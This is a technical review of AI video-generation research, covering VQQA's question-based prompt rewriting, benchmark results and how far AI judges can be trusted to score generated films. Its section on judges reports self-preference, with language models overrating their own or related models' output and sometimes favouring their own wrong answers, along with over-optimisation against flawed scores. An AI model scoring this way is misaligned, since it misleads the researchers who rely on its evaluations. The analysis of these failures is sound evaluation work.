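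The true number of errors is probably higher. The judge's instructions are to ignore small differences, such as accessories or slight changes to an outfit. When the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand, they agreed with 80 percent. The test also covers only the first frame of each clip, so it would miss a face that changed halfway through and changed back by the end. Many of these first frames are stills that the system had already checked and corrected, which makes them the part of the clip most likely to be right.

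Inconsistent places remain the main weakness. In one failure, the image model drew a room that resembled the reference but had a different layout. In another, a wooden table appeared when a waiter brought coffee. The checking model can often detect such errors, but two rounds of correction don't always fix them. The checking model also sometimes misses smaller errors, such as a slight change in the colour of a checked shirt.

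Longer clips would mean fewer joins where such errors can enter. One of Google's products now allows clips of up to 15 seconds. At that length, a ten-minute video would need about 40 clips instead of 80, but the video model would have to stay consistent for longer within each clip.

Do and colleagues also warn that their checks rest on assumptions about what good video looks like, which may not suit every style or culture. In a dream sequence, for example, the workshop might be meant to change whenever Ilse turns round. Unless the storyline specified this, A²RD would probably treat each change as an error and try to reverse it.

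## VQQA: improving a prompt by asking questions about the video

VQQA (Video Quality Question Answering) works on one clip at a time, whereas Co-Director, CANVAS and A²RD try to keep several shots consistent with one another. A multimodal model writes questions about the clip, scores the clip on each question and uses the low scores to rewrite the prompt. The video model then makes another clip from the rewritten prompt. Because the method changes only the prompt, it works even with commercial video models whose weights are secret.

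### From questions to a new prompt

Song and colleagues divide the work among three agents. The first writes the questions. It writes 5 to 10 from the prompt alone, about whether the main subjects, actions and relationships appear in the video. It then views the clip and writes 8 to 10 more about defects, such as objects that vanish, limbs that warp or movement that breaks the laws of physics. If the user has supplied reference pictures, it adds 5 to 10 questions for each one. Every question begins "On a scale of 0-100, how", and the agent's instructions call for specific questions, such as how free of warping the wheels are in a clip of racing cars.

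The instructions contain at least one mistake, a worked example that pairs a prompt about a waving NATO flag with questions about an eagle, two bears and a river.

The second agent watches the clip and answers each question with a whole number. Scores of 20 or below mean the feature is missing or badly broken, and scores from 41 to 60 mean noticeable flaws. This agent gives no reasons, so the third agent writes the criticism. It receives the clip, the questions and scores, the original and current prompts, and a history of earlier rounds. It names the flaw behind each low score, guesses which words in the prompt caused it, and writes a new prompt. Its instructions forbid making the task easier by dropping something the user asked for. For example, if the user asked for a red car driving fast over a bridge and the wheels come out warped, the agent may add a request for stable wheels but may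 not change the scene to show a parked car.

Song and colleagues call this criticism a "semantic gradient", after the calculation that traces a neural network's error back to its weights. The comparison is loose because the agent's explanation is a guess and the next clip may be worse.

For this reason a separate rating decides which clip wins. The multimodal model gives each clip a number from 0 to 100 for how well it matches the original prompt, and VQQA returns the clip with the highest rating, which may be the first one. If S*ₜ is the highest rating after *t* clips, the loop stops when either of these holds:

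S*ₜ ≥ γ

S*ₜ − S*ₜ₋ₖ ≤ ε

Here γ is the target, for example 100, *k* is the number of rounds the system waits for an improvement, and ε is the smallest improvement that counts. Suppose *k* is 3, ε is 0 and the ratings are 60, 85, 80, 85 and 82. After the fourth clip, the best rating is 25 points above the first rating, so the loop continues. After the fifth, the best rating has stayed at 85 for three rounds, so the loop stops.

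The paper gives two different figures for how long the loop runs. In an appendix on cost, it stops after 1.245 rewrites on average. In an analysis of the stopping rule with *k* set to 3, it takes 3.8 to 4.2 rounds. The appendix doesn't give its value of *k*, so either *k* was smaller there or many clips soon reached the target. Song and colleagues report their main results for four rewrites, which make five clips per prompt.

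### A flower bud that stayed shut

One complete run in the paper uses Gemini 3 Pro for the agents and CogVideoX-5B, an open model, to generate the video. The original prompt was for a flower bud "blooming into a full flower". The first clip showed a sharp, steady bud that never opened. The second was much the same, as the lowest scores for each clip show.

| Clip | Question (on a scale of 0–100) | Score |
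|---|---|---|
| 1 | How clearly does the bud bloom? | 5 |
| 1 | How clearly is a full flower shown by the end of the video? | 5 |
| 2 | How clearly does the bud open wide to reveal a fully blossomed flower? | 5 |
| 2 | How clearly do the closed petals separate, unfurl, and expand outward? | 25 |

After the first clip, the third agent concluded that the video model had treated "blooming" as a description of the flower rather than an action to show. The new prompt therefore described the action in visible steps, with petals that "visibly separate, unfurl, and expand outward", and specified "smooth, continuous motion".

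The second clip had a better, steadier picture, but the bud stayed shut. The agent's analysis suggested that the request for smooth motion may have encouraged the model to keep changes small. The agent replaced that request with "high motion" and stressed the contrast between start and finish by describing a closed green bud that "rapidly bursts open" as yellow and orange petals emerge. The third clip scored 100, and the loop ended.

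Better wording may explain this, but it could also be luck. Each attempt after the first clip uses a new random seed, the number that determines the starting noise, so the noise changed along with the prompt. To separate the effects of wording and noise, Song and colleagues would have to run the original prompt with the third clip's seed.

The run also shows how a prompt can acquire details by accident. The first rewrite doesn't mention colour, and the second specifies yellow and orange only to force a visible change. The questions for the second clip repeat phrases from the rewritten prompt, so a later round could mark down a pink flower that would have suited the user. The final rating uses the original prompt, which partly guards against this.

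### What the questions catch and what they miss

The separate scores for the first clip narrowed the fault down to the missing movement, which gave the third agent something to change. A single score of 40 would not have shown whether the picture was blurred, the flower was the wrong kind or nothing had moved.

Song and colleagues tested how well the questions find flaws. They took generated videos that came with written assessments by a Claude model, and used GPT-5.2 to extract a list of concrete flaws from the assessments. Another model then matched VQQA's questions to the flaws. The questions covered 96.55 percent of the flaws, and 82.08 percent of the flaws also received a score below 60, low enough to count as detected. When Gemini 3 Pro listed each video's flaws without writing questions first, it found 70.18 percent.

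VQQA missed about 18 percent of the flaws. Only about a fifth of those misses happened because no question covered the flaw. In the rest, VQQA generated a suitable question but gave too high a score. Better questions would therefore not help much, but a model that scores more strictly or detects flaws better might.

The true share of flaws that no question covers is probably higher, because the list contains only flaws that the Claude model found. Suppose the hands of Ilse's clock run backwards. Her prompt doesn't mention the clock's hands, so the first batch of questions doesn't cover them, and the second batch may be mostly about her fingers. The third agent also watches the clip and could detect the problem itself. If it doesn't, the clock's hands will be correct in the next clip only by chance.

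The test doesn't measure false alarms either. Song and colleagues report a precision of 99.28 percent, but this is the share of questions that were relevant to the video. A system that gave every feature a score of 10 would keep that precision and raise its detection rate to 96.55 percent, while reporting dozens of nonexistent faults to the third agent.

### The gains on two benchmarks

T2V-CompBench has 1,400 prompts, about ten words long on average, and tests whether a model can combine things correctly. Its seven categories include the number of objects, their positions and their interactions. A typical prompt, shown on Song and colleagues' project page, is "A book on the right of a bird". VBench2 (also called VBench-2.0) has 1,013 prompts and tests for subtler faults in five areas: human fidelity (believable bodies), controllability, creativity, physics and common sense.

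All the systems in this table made their clips with CogVideoX-5B. In the best-of-five rows, the model made five clips from the unchanged prompt and a judge picked one. VQAScore is a judge that uses a single general question, whether the video shows what the prompt describes.

| Method | Clips to choose from | T2V-CompBench | VBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 41.89 | 41.98 |
| VPO, a trained prompt rewriter | 1 | 48.55 | 43.34 |
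| Best of five, picked by Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 47.29 | 44.76 |
| Best of five, picked by VQAScore | 5 | 48.70 | 46.95 |
| VQQA with GPT-4o | 5 | 51.30 | 48.18 |
| VQQA with Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 53.46 | 50.41 |

The abstract reports gains of 11.57 points on T2V-CompBench and 8.43 on VBench2, which match the table. Both gains compare VQQA using five clips with a baseline using one. VQQA leads the best competitor that also uses five clips by 4.76 points on T2V-CompBench and 3.46 on VBench2. On both benchmarks, generating five clips and picking one with VQAScore achieves about 59 percent of VQQA's full gain.

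The 11.57-point gain may also be too generous because Song and colleagues took the score for the original prompts from the benchmark's public leaderboard instead of generating those clips themselves. In the category for consistent attributes (the right colour on the right object, for example), the leaderboard score is 61.64, while all four best-of-five methods scored between 79 and 81. With Veo 3.1, choosing from five clips raised the score in the same category by only about two points. A gap of at least 17 points, whichever judge picks the clip, suggests that the leaderboard clips came from a different set-up. This category contributes 3.3 of the 11.57 points.

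With Gemini 3 Pro, VQQA helped most with consistent attributes, which rose by 22.94 points, followed by actions (15.17), positions (14.31) and counting (13.85). Motion barely improved, from 26.58 to 27.73, and best-of-five with Gemini scored higher, at 28.63. Dynamic attributes, which cover changes such as a bud opening, rose from 2.19 to 7.92, which is still very low. The flower that finally bloomed is therefore far from typical of this video model's results.

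VQQA raised the physics score on VBench2 from 38.57 to 54.26. When Gemini only picked among five ordinary clips, the score was 31.05, lower than for a single clip. The improvement therefore probably comes from the rewritten prompts, not from Gemini's ability to spot physical errors.

Song and colleagues also tried Veo 3.1, a much stronger model that already rewrites prompts internally. VQQA raised its T2V-CompBench score from 55.93 to 61.81, while best-of-five with VQAScore reached 59.51. VQQA's lead over that method was smaller with this model, at 2.3 points. On VBench-I2V, which tests clips that start from a picture, every method scored above 96 and VQQA beat the next-best method by 0.23 points.

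VPO rewrites a prompt once, before any video is generated, and with one clip it nearly matched best-of-five on T2V-CompBench. The paper doesn't compare VQQA with a version in which Gemini writes five detailed prompts without seeing a clip, then picks the best result. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the benefit of the questions from the benefit of longer prompts, though the gain on Veo suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. The paper also reports no human ratings.

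### One score for choosing, many for correcting

The ablations support using the questions to correct a clip but not to choose one. VQQA normally returns the clip with the highest overall rating. Its average score fell by 1.02 points when it always returned the last clip instead, and by 1.86 points when it chose the clip with the highest average across all the questions.

Song and colleagues explain that an average misses how well the video works as a whole. Another, simpler explanation is that each clip gets its own questions, so the averages don't measure the same things. About half or more of the questions also concern picture quality, so a beautiful clip of a bud that never opens can do well on most of them.

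They also tried showing the overall rating to the agent that rewrites the prompt, and concluded that it distracts the agent from specific faults. Their results support this for only one of the two models they tested. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score fell from 54.07 to 52.66, but with Gemini 3 Pro it rose slightly, from 53.46 to 53.55.

### Other methods that rewrite prompts

VQQA is one of several recent methods that spend extra computation on improving the prompt and leave the video model unchanged. *VISTA* (Do, Wan and colleagues, 2025) first turns the user's idea into a timed plan and generates several videos. It compares the videos in pairs, three critics examine the winner's pictures, sound and context, and another agent rewrites the prompt for the next round. VISTA won up to 60 percent of its pairwise comparisons with earlier methods. Rahman, Sheng and Meo (2026) report in *Retrieval,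 Refinement, and Ranking for Text-to-Video Generation via Prompt Optimization* that VISTA can require up to 150 videos per prompt. VQQA uses only five, but Song and colleagues did not test the two methods against each other.

RAPO, another method from 2025, looks up phrases related to the prompt in a database and works them into a longer description before generating the video. This can badly distort the prompt, as in an example from Rahman and colleagues where "A tranquil tableau of barn" became a lively show with a farmer in pink who eats hay. A later version, *RAPO++* (2025), also uses feedback from finished videos. It stores earlier prompts with their scores and mismatches, much like VQQA's history or A²RD's prompt memory.

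Feedback from a multimodal model doesn't always help. When Rahman and colleagues added a GPT-4o critic to their system, which used the video model LaVie, the score for matching the prompt fell from 69.44 to 66.35, below LaVie's score with the original short prompts. In one case, the user wanted a small bird on a flower stem. The bird appeared in the first clip but was missing from the clip made after the rewrite.

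GPT-4o improved results in VQQA, so the model alone can't explain the failure. VQQA asks more than a dozen specific questions, whereas Rahman and colleagues' critic gave four broad scores and concentrated on the lowest. Their instructions also showed how to emphasise a word with the placeholder "KEYWORD", and GPT-4o copied the placeholder into the prompt about the bird. The results are consistent with specific questions working better, but the two systems differ in too many ways to show that they do.

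### Forty good clips are not yet a film

Do and colleagues note that VQQA improves individual clips but not the continuity between them. Its question writer receives only one clip and the prompt for it, so it can't generate questions about whether Ilse's face or the window's position has changed since the previous clip.

Using VQQA separately on each clip of a long video could make the clips less alike. If Ilse's clock looks blurred in the first shot, the rewritten prompt might specify a round brass clock with Roman numerals. The second shot's prompt would not contain those details, and its rewrite might make the clock square. Both clips could score 100 even though the clocks differ. VQQA's final choice of clip has the same weakness, because the clip that best matches its own prompt may fit worst with its neighbours.

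Reference pictures would reduce the problem. If every clip came with the same picture of Ilse, VQQA could check her face and cardigan against it each time. The question writer is also instructed to skip any detail in the picture that contradicts the prompt, so a raincoat called for in the prompt would not count as a mistake. But the picture can't show that she gave the clock away in the third shot. Unless the prompt for the last shot mentions the gap on the shelf, VQQA has no basis for a question about it, and a clip with the clock back in its place could be chosen.

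## Whether the AI judges can be trusted

The model that picks VQQA's final clip can only penalize faults it detects. The AI judges that produced most of the scores for the other three methods have the same limit. An AI judge is a multimodal model that receives a picture or video, any reference images and a list of criteria, and returns a score. On GenAd-Bench, Co-Director's advertising test, Gemini 3 Pro also writes one or two sentences of reasoning before each score.

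Researchers use AI judges mainly because there are so many films to watch. Song and colleagues compared eleven systems on 200 advertising tasks, producing 2,200 films with four scores each. Their human study covered only 300 films, from six systems on 50 tasks, but still took 1,500 viewings because five raters watched each film.

### Steering and scoring

These papers use AI judges in two ways. During generation, a judge's scores determine which version the system keeps, and its criticism often shapes the next attempt. Afterward, a judge scores the finished work so that researchers can compare the system with others.

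| Method | Steers generation | Scores the result | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Director | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 50 tasks |
| CANVAS | a multimodal model that answers questions about each candidate | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5 as a second judge | 60 scenes |
| A²RD | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro for narrative; other software for most measures of consistency | 40 one-minute prompts |
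| VQQA | Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-4o | public benchmarks with their own scoring models | none |

Co-Director separates the two jobs least. Gemini 3 Pro does both, and although its instructions differ, in each job it is told to assess how well the film suits its audience, whether it holds attention and whether anything breaks the laws of physics. VQQA separates the jobs most, though one of its benchmarks, VBench2, also relies on multimodal models.

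### The objection, premise by premise

Using a similar judge for both jobs invites an objection, which runs as follows:

1. The system makes several versions and keeps the one its judge scores highest.
2. The judge's score depends partly on quality that people would notice and partly on quirks of the judge, such as a high score for moody lighting.
3. The final judge has similar quirks.
4. The final score therefore rises by more than the quality does, and it could rise even if people saw no improvement.

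As an invented example, suppose a film's score is the sum of its quality and a bonus from the judge's quirks. The two are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 5 points across films, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points. The highest-scoring of four films will on average be 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 7.3 points. A final judge with the same quirks would measure that full gain, but people would see only the half that comes from quality, about 3.6 points.

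More generally, if scores follow a bell curve and *r* is the correlation between the judge's scores and quality, choosing with that judge achieves a fraction *r* of the improvement a perfect judge would achieve. In the example, *r* is 0.71. If *r* were zero, the judge's choices would be no better for viewers than random ones, but its scores would still go up.

The first premise is true of all four methods. The other two premises depend on the judge, so the objection is stronger for some results than for others.

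### Self-preference and over-optimisation

Two faults can make a judge's scores too high. Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own output, or that of related models, higher than the quality deserves. It can affect even a single film that no judge helped to select. Over-optimisation happens when a system optimises for a flawed score so heavily that the score stops tracking what it should measure. It gets worse with more selection, and it can happen even if the judge comes from an unrelated company.

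Spiliopoulou and colleagues studied the first fault, self-preference, in *Play Favorites* (2025) by comparing nine language models' scores with those of human experts on more than 5,000 answers. Using the human scores to account for real differences in quality, they found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models in their own model families. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Much of the self-preference they found was justified because the stronger models had given better answers, but some models still favoured their own answers when these were wrong.

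In Co-Director, Gemini 3 Pro writes the script and a related image model draws the keyframes, so a judge from the same model family could favor their output. Both studies concern text, so they cannot show how large that preference would be for video.

The standard experiment on over-optimisation is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large scoring model in place of human opinion, trained smaller models to imitate it, and then selected text by the smaller models' scores. As the selection became heavier, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Choosing the best of four films is light selection, so by itself it is more likely to exaggerate an improvement than to make the films worse.

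Developers can also over-optimise by hand. Song and colleagues tuned Co-Director on one half of GenAd-Bench and tested it on the other. This prevents them from fitting the system to particular products in the test, but not to what the judge scores highly, which is the same in both halves. The rival systems had no such tuning.

### How closely Co-Director's judge agreed with people

Song and colleagues checked their judge by comparing its scores with the human ratings from the 50 tasks. The table gives correlations with the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement. It also gives the average difference between two individual ratings on the five-point scale.

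| Measure | Correlation, one person | Correlation, AI judge | Difference, two people | Difference, AI judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to logo and product | 0.733 | 0.601 | 0.644 | 1.016 |
| Fit with the audience | 0.751 | 0.647 | 0.548 | 0.770 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.596 | 0.848 |
| Visual quality | 0.705 | 0.345 | 0.642 | 0.945 |

For the first three measures, the judge is a usable but clearly worse substitute for another person. For visual quality it is a poor substitute, because its scores share about 12 percent of their variation with a person's scores, compared with about 50 percent between two people, as measured by the squared correlation.

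The paper also reports Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement within a whole group of raters. For visual quality, it is 0.578 among people and 0.469 with the judge included, which makes the judge look better than the correlation does. But if the second group is five people and the judge, ten of its fifteen pairs include only people, and their agreement with each other raises the figure.

Song and colleagues say that people watching at normal speed often don't mind a brief glitch, while the model analyses frames and penalises every inconsistency. They therefore call the visual score "a strict physical quality gate". Strictness alone can't explain the low correlation, because taking 20 points off every film would not change the correlation. The judge would also have to penalise faults that have little to do with what viewers dislike.

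The judge also wasn't consistently strict. When people's 1-to-5 ratings for visual quality are converted to a 0-to-100 scale, they average about 33 for MovieAgent's films and 38 for AniMaker's. The judge's scores averaged 52 and 54. It was harsher than people only on Veo 3.1 and Kling. These averages come from different sets of tasks, but scores 16 to 20 points higher than people's are hard to reconcile with a strict gate.

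The judge may instead have missed faults that people saw. By default, Gemini samples one frame per second of video, so it would receive about 12 frames of a 12-second advertisement and could miss a jerky movement or a hand that deforms between them. The scoring instructions may also contribute, since they reward dramatic lighting under visual quality and viewers may care less about it.

### A lead of 17.8 points or 6

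People rated Co-Director 0.25 points higher than Veo 3.1 on a 1-to-5 scale, which is equivalent to about 6 points out of 100. The AI judge scored it 17.8 points higher. The AI judge also gave Co-Director a larger lead than people did on every measure, from fit with the audience (10.6 points, against 5.3 from people) to faithfulness to the logo and product (22.1 against 8).

Part of the difference may arise because the judge's averages cover 200 tasks and the human ratings only 50. If the lead the judge measured varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average for a random sample of 50 would usually be within about 6 points of the true average. That could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. Song and colleagues could remove this uncertainty by publishing the judge's average for each system on the same 50 tasks.

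People also don't seem to have avoided the ends of the scale, which would have shrunk every difference between systems. Across the six systems they rated, the highest and lowest human averages are 22 points apart after conversion, and the judge's are 23 apart.

Comparing the systems one by one suggests another explanation:

| System | People, converted to 0–100 | AI judge | Judge minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
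| Co-Director | 74.0 | 81.4 | +7.4 |
| MovieAgent | 55.5 | 65.3 | +9.8 |
| AniMaker | 51.8 | 62.2 | +10.4 |
| Wan 2.6 | 62.0 | 65.0 | +3.0 |
| Veo 3.1 | 67.8 | 63.6 | −4.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 64.8 | 58.4 | −6.4 |

The judge scored all three agent systems higher than people did, by a wider margin than for any of the single video models. Self-preference could explain this, since Gemini 3 Pro wrote the scripts for all three. Another possible explanation is that the judge gave too much weight to a clear story and too little to bad motion.

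The pattern gives less support to the idea that Co-Director's own selection inflated its score. Neither MovieAgent nor AniMaker chose its films with Co-Director's judge, yet both received an even larger bonus. Co-Director's lead over MovieAgent was 18.5 points in the human ratings and 16.1 in the judge's, and its lead over AniMaker was 22.3 and 19.2. Three systems are too few to settle the question, but this evidence suggests that the judge overrates films made by agents in general.

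The judge was also unreliable in ranking Co-Director's five rivals. They form ten pairs, and the judge and the human raters disagreed about which system was better in six of them. A new system's lead of three or four points on this benchmark would therefore be little evidence that people would prefer its films.

The bandit's 5.7-point lead over random search is harder to assess because there are no human ratings for random search. Both use the same pipeline, so any general bias toward agent-made films in the scoring would cancel out. But the bandit also learns from a judge very similar to the one that scores the result, so this lead is more open to the objection than the lead over MovieAgent.

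### A second judge for CANVAS

Mondal and colleagues asked three people with experience of evaluating images to score pairs of storyboard frames by the same rules as the AI judges. They then calculated how well each model's scores correlated with the experts':

| Judge | Backgrounds | Characters | Props |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

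Gemini 3 Pro Image, which drew the storyboards, gave scores that matched the experts' least closely, and Mondal and colleagues used the other two models as judges. These correlations are much better than Co-Director's for visual quality, perhaps because whether two images show the same door is a narrower question than whether an image looks good.

The sample was small, and the paper gives its size as 100 pairs in the text but 50 in the table's caption. For a measured correlation of 0.71, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.80 with 100 pairs, or from 0.54 to 0.83 with 50. The differences between the first two judges are therefore too small to show which is better. The pairs came only from the two existing benchmarks, so nobody checked the judges on HardContinuityBench, where rooms return after the longest gaps.

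The main text also cites an agreement of 0.74 as evidence that ContinuityEval matches human judgement. According to the appendix, this figure measures how closely the three experts agreed with one another, so it isn't evidence about the AI judges.

The second scoring is more convincing. On ViStoryBench-Lite, GPT-5 ranked all five storyboard systems in the same order as Gemini 2.5 Flash did for backgrounds, props and characters, and CANVAS's lead over the strongest baseline was about the same size or larger. A bias toward Gemini's images could not easily explain the lead, because all five systems generated their images with the same Gemini model and would have benefited equally.

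Over-optimisation can't explain much of the result for places either, since CANVAS's scores for backgrounds barely fell when it stopped selecting candidates. It could explain more of the result for characters, because more than half of CANVAS's lead there came from selection. CANVAS also led on characters when GPT-5 was the judge, but two AI judges can make the same mistakes. The blind human preferences are better evidence, although the raters worked in the authors' research group.

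### Where the judge and the viewers agreed

A²RD provides the best evidence that an AI judge can be trusted. Do and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to correct the videos and Gemini 3 Pro to score the narrative, so the judge might have favored the work of a related model. But people also rated videos from the same 40 one-minute prompts, and they saw a similar improvement. A²RD's narrative score was higher than last-frame chaining's by 15 points out of 100 with the AI judge and 16 with people. It was higher than VideoMemory's by 23 points with the AI judge and 28 with people.

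The judge and the human raters also ranked the systems similarly. Their narrative rankings differed on only two of the 21 pairs among the seven systems, both involving ViMax. The judge also scored each video several times and combined the results, which reduces random error but would not remove a consistent bias.

Most of the consistency scores didn't come from a language model. Do and colleagues also used six standard measures of picture quality from VBench, an existing benchmark. A²RD was close to the best system on most of them but had the worst score for flicker, 0.958, against 0.964 to 0.991 for the others. The difference is small, and people still preferred A²RD's videos, but it shows that scores from outside the loop can reveal side effects the loop wasn't instructed to prevent.

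The evidence is weaker for longer videos. The researchers agreed with the AI judge on obvious errors 80 percent of the time, but that figure comes from a subset of unstated size and doesn't show how many errors the judge missed. For the one-minute videos, there are no figures on how often human raters agreed with each other, so readers can't compare the judge with a typical person as they can in the Co-Director study.

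### What VQQA shows about choosing by score

Song and colleagues tested VQQA on outside benchmarks, so they could check directly for over-optimisation. They ran the loop for ten rounds on the 1,400 prompts of T2V-CompBench and plotted the internal rating alongside the benchmark score. If VQQA had been over-optimising for its judge, the rating would have kept rising while the benchmark score stalled or fell. Both rose quickly for about four rounds and then levelled off. This is good evidence against severe over-optimisation at that scale, though no people watched the clips.

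A judge can still choose badly, as Gemini did on VBench2's physics measure. A single clip scored 38.57 there, and the score for the best of five depended on which model picked it:

| Model that picked the clip | Physics score |
|---|---|
| VQAScore | 42.49 |
| GPT-4o | 41.03 |
| VideoScore2 | 35.46 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.05 |

A clip chosen at random from five should do about as well as a single clip, so three of the five judges apparently did worse than chance. Gemini and the two GPT models were instructed to rate only how well a clip matched its prompt. A clip that clearly shows an event happening in an impossible way may match the prompt better than one where little happens, so choosing by this score can favor impossible events.

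Training a judge on human ratings doesn't solve the problem either. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained *VideoScore2* on 27,168 videos that people had rated for visual quality, match with the prompt and physical plausibility. On the accompanying test, which uses scores from 1 to 5, its accuracy was 44.35 percent, almost six percentage points higher than the next-best judge's. In VQQA's tests, picking clips by VideoScore2's prompt-match rating gave a lower total on both benchmarks than picking them by VQAScore.

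The VQQA paper's check on its questions combined models from three companies, which reduces the risk of self-preference but not the risk that the models all miss the same things.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Co-Director would be the best system to test because its judge does both jobs. For each of GenAd-Bench's 200 test tasks, researchers could make eight films with Co-Director's pipeline and eight with Veo 3.1 alone. They would choose the creative directions at random to keep the films independent. They would pick one film from sets of one, two, four and eight in three ways: with Gemini 3 Pro, with a judge from another company, and at random. Both judges would score every chosen film, and people who didn't know its origin would compare it with another film for the same task.

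The three explanations predict different results:

- If the improvement is real, people's preference for the chosen films grows along with the judge's scores as the number of films increases.
- If the system is over-optimising, Gemini's scores keep rising with more films while people's preference levels off or falls.
- If Gemini favours its own family's work, it overrates Co-Director's films compared with people even when there is only one film to choose from, and the outside judge doesn't.

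Random choice would be the control, since it should bring no improvement however many films there are. Giving Veo the same number of attempts would show how much of Co-Director's lead comes from having more films to choose from. A separate run with the bandit switched on could test whether people notice any benefit from it.

The human part would be manageable. Researchers need about 200 independent comparisons, one per task, to distinguish a 60 percent preference from a 50 percent one at the usual significance level and power. One person could watch 200 pairs of 12-second films in 80 minutes, plus the time to answer.

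## Building coherence into the video model itself

Co-Director, CANVAS, A²RD and VQQA leave the video model unchanged and make up for its short memory with plans, stored pictures, judges and retries. Other researchers train the model to handle longer stretches of video. In the notation v = M(p, C), Google's methods improve the prompt p and the conditions C, while training changes M. Some trained models generate a few frames at a time and keep a running memory. Others generate several shots together, or one shot at a time using keyframes from earlier shots.

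### A few frames at a time

A model that generates frames in order usually learns to produce the next frames of real footage from the earlier ones. In use, it works from frames it generated itself, which have small flaws that real footage doesn't have. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The model handles the flaws badly and adds new ones, so the picture gradually degrades, often becoming too saturated or too sharp.

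*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed the mismatch by training the model on its own output. During training, the model generates a complete five-second video, basing each group of frames on the groups it has just made. The training software then measures how far the whole video is from realistic ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

The running memory is a cache of the network's intermediate calculations for the most recent frames. When the cache is full, each new entry replaces the oldest. The computation per frame therefore stays the same, and in principle the video can continue forever.

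One experiment shows the benefit. Models generated video in groups of frames and then one frame at a time, which adds many more steps where errors can enter. A model trained on real frames fell from 83.58 to 80.34 on the VBench benchmark, but the Self Forcing model barely changed, from 84.31 to 84.26. The Self Forcing model also generated 17 frames a second on one graphics processor (GPU), slightly faster than its videos play.

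Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quality still falls in videos much longer than those used in training. *Rolling Forcing* (2025) describes the build-up of errors beyond the trained length as severe. In an example from *Focused Forcing* (2026), a dog's appearance became less and less stable, although the Self Forcing model averaged 96.61 out of 100 for keeping subjects consistent in long videos.

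*Self-Forcing++* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to videos of 4 minutes and 15 seconds, more than 50 times the length its baseline could manage. The student model generates a long video, and the original short-video model acts as a teacher, guiding the student's training on segments of that video. The teacher can improve any few seconds of a four-minute video even though it can't generate a whole one.

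However, this kind of video involves few of the difficulties of storytelling. One prompt on the *Self-Forcing++* project page, for example, describes a tropical fish gliding through a coral reef. No character leaves and comes back, and the scene never cuts to another place.

A video model also needs a better memory to generate a story like Ilse's. According to *Memory Forcing* (2026), streaming systems typically keep the recent frames and a few from the opening. In her story, the opening frames would preserve her face and the workshop, but some time after the boy took the clock, neither group would include the town square. The opening frames would also still show the clock on the shelf, even though the boy had taken it.

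Training on the model's own output leaves other problems. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) explains that, to save memory, the training software treats earlier frames as fixed when it calculates corrections, so it can't trace a flaw in the fourth second back through the frames that led to it. This is a credit assignment problem inside a single network. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) adds that colour shifts and blurring persist even without the mismatch between training and use, so exposure bias can't be their only cause.

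### Several shots at once

HoloCine, a model from researchers at Ant Group and several universities, generates all the shots of a scene at once, as a model would generate an ordinary clip. The first shot can therefore adapt to the last, as well as the last to the first.

*HoloCine* (2025) describes two changes that make this workable. First, each shot draws only on the description of the whole scene and its own instructions, because the instructions for any one shot tend to get lost in a long prompt. Second, the network reduces computation by comparing every region with every other region only within a shot. Between shots, it uses a small summary of each shot, such as the first frame.

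Suppose a scene has N shots with L regions each, and each summary contains S regions. The approximate number of comparisons is

(N × L)² if the network compares everything

N × (L² + L × N × S) with summaries

With 12 shots and summaries one twentieth the size of a shot, using summaries reduces the total from 144 L² to 19.2 L², a factor of 7.5. In the tests, consistency between shots was nearly the same with summaries (0.7225) as with full comparison (0.7231). It fell to 0.6761 when the shots could not exchange any information.

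The developers trained HoloCine on 400,000 samples from films and television, each up to a minute long with at most 13 shots. It scored 0.98 for cutting where the prompt specifies a cut, while the next-best model scored 0.54. In one example, a blue magnet in the background of the first shot reappeared in the same place in the fifth.

In one failure, the first shot shows an empty glass, someone pours water into it in the second, and it is empty again in the third. The developers explain that the model prioritized matching the first shot over showing the result of the action. The same fault would return a moved object to its original place in a later shot.

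### One shot at a time, with stored keyframes

*StoryMem* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance and Nanyang Technological University, trains the video model Wan 2.2 to use frames from earlier shots. After each shot, software selects up to three good-looking frames that differ from one another, and adds them to a memory if they show something new. The model receives the stored frames along with the text for the next shot.

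The model normally numbers its frames from zero to keep track of time. Zhang and colleagues give the stored frames negative numbers, so the model treats them as earlier events rather than the opening of the new shot. Training required only five-second clips, grouped by related content. It added about 0.7 billion weights to a model that uses 14 billion.

In tests on minute-long stories with 8 to 12 shots, StoryMem scored 0.507 for consistency across shots, compared with 0.463 for HoloCine and 0.394 for Wan 2.2 generating each shot separately. People who compared StoryMem's videos with HoloCine's found StoryMem more consistent in 45 percent of cases and HoloCine in 13 percent, and called the rest ties.

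The software keeps three early frames in memory permanently and drops the oldest of the others when space runs short. This simple rule would be harmful in some stories. Since one shot can supply three frames, Ilse's first shot could fill every permanent place with pictures of the clock on its shelf, and the model would receive those pictures again for the last shot. The software checks whether a frame is sharp and attractive, but not whether what it shows is still true in the story.

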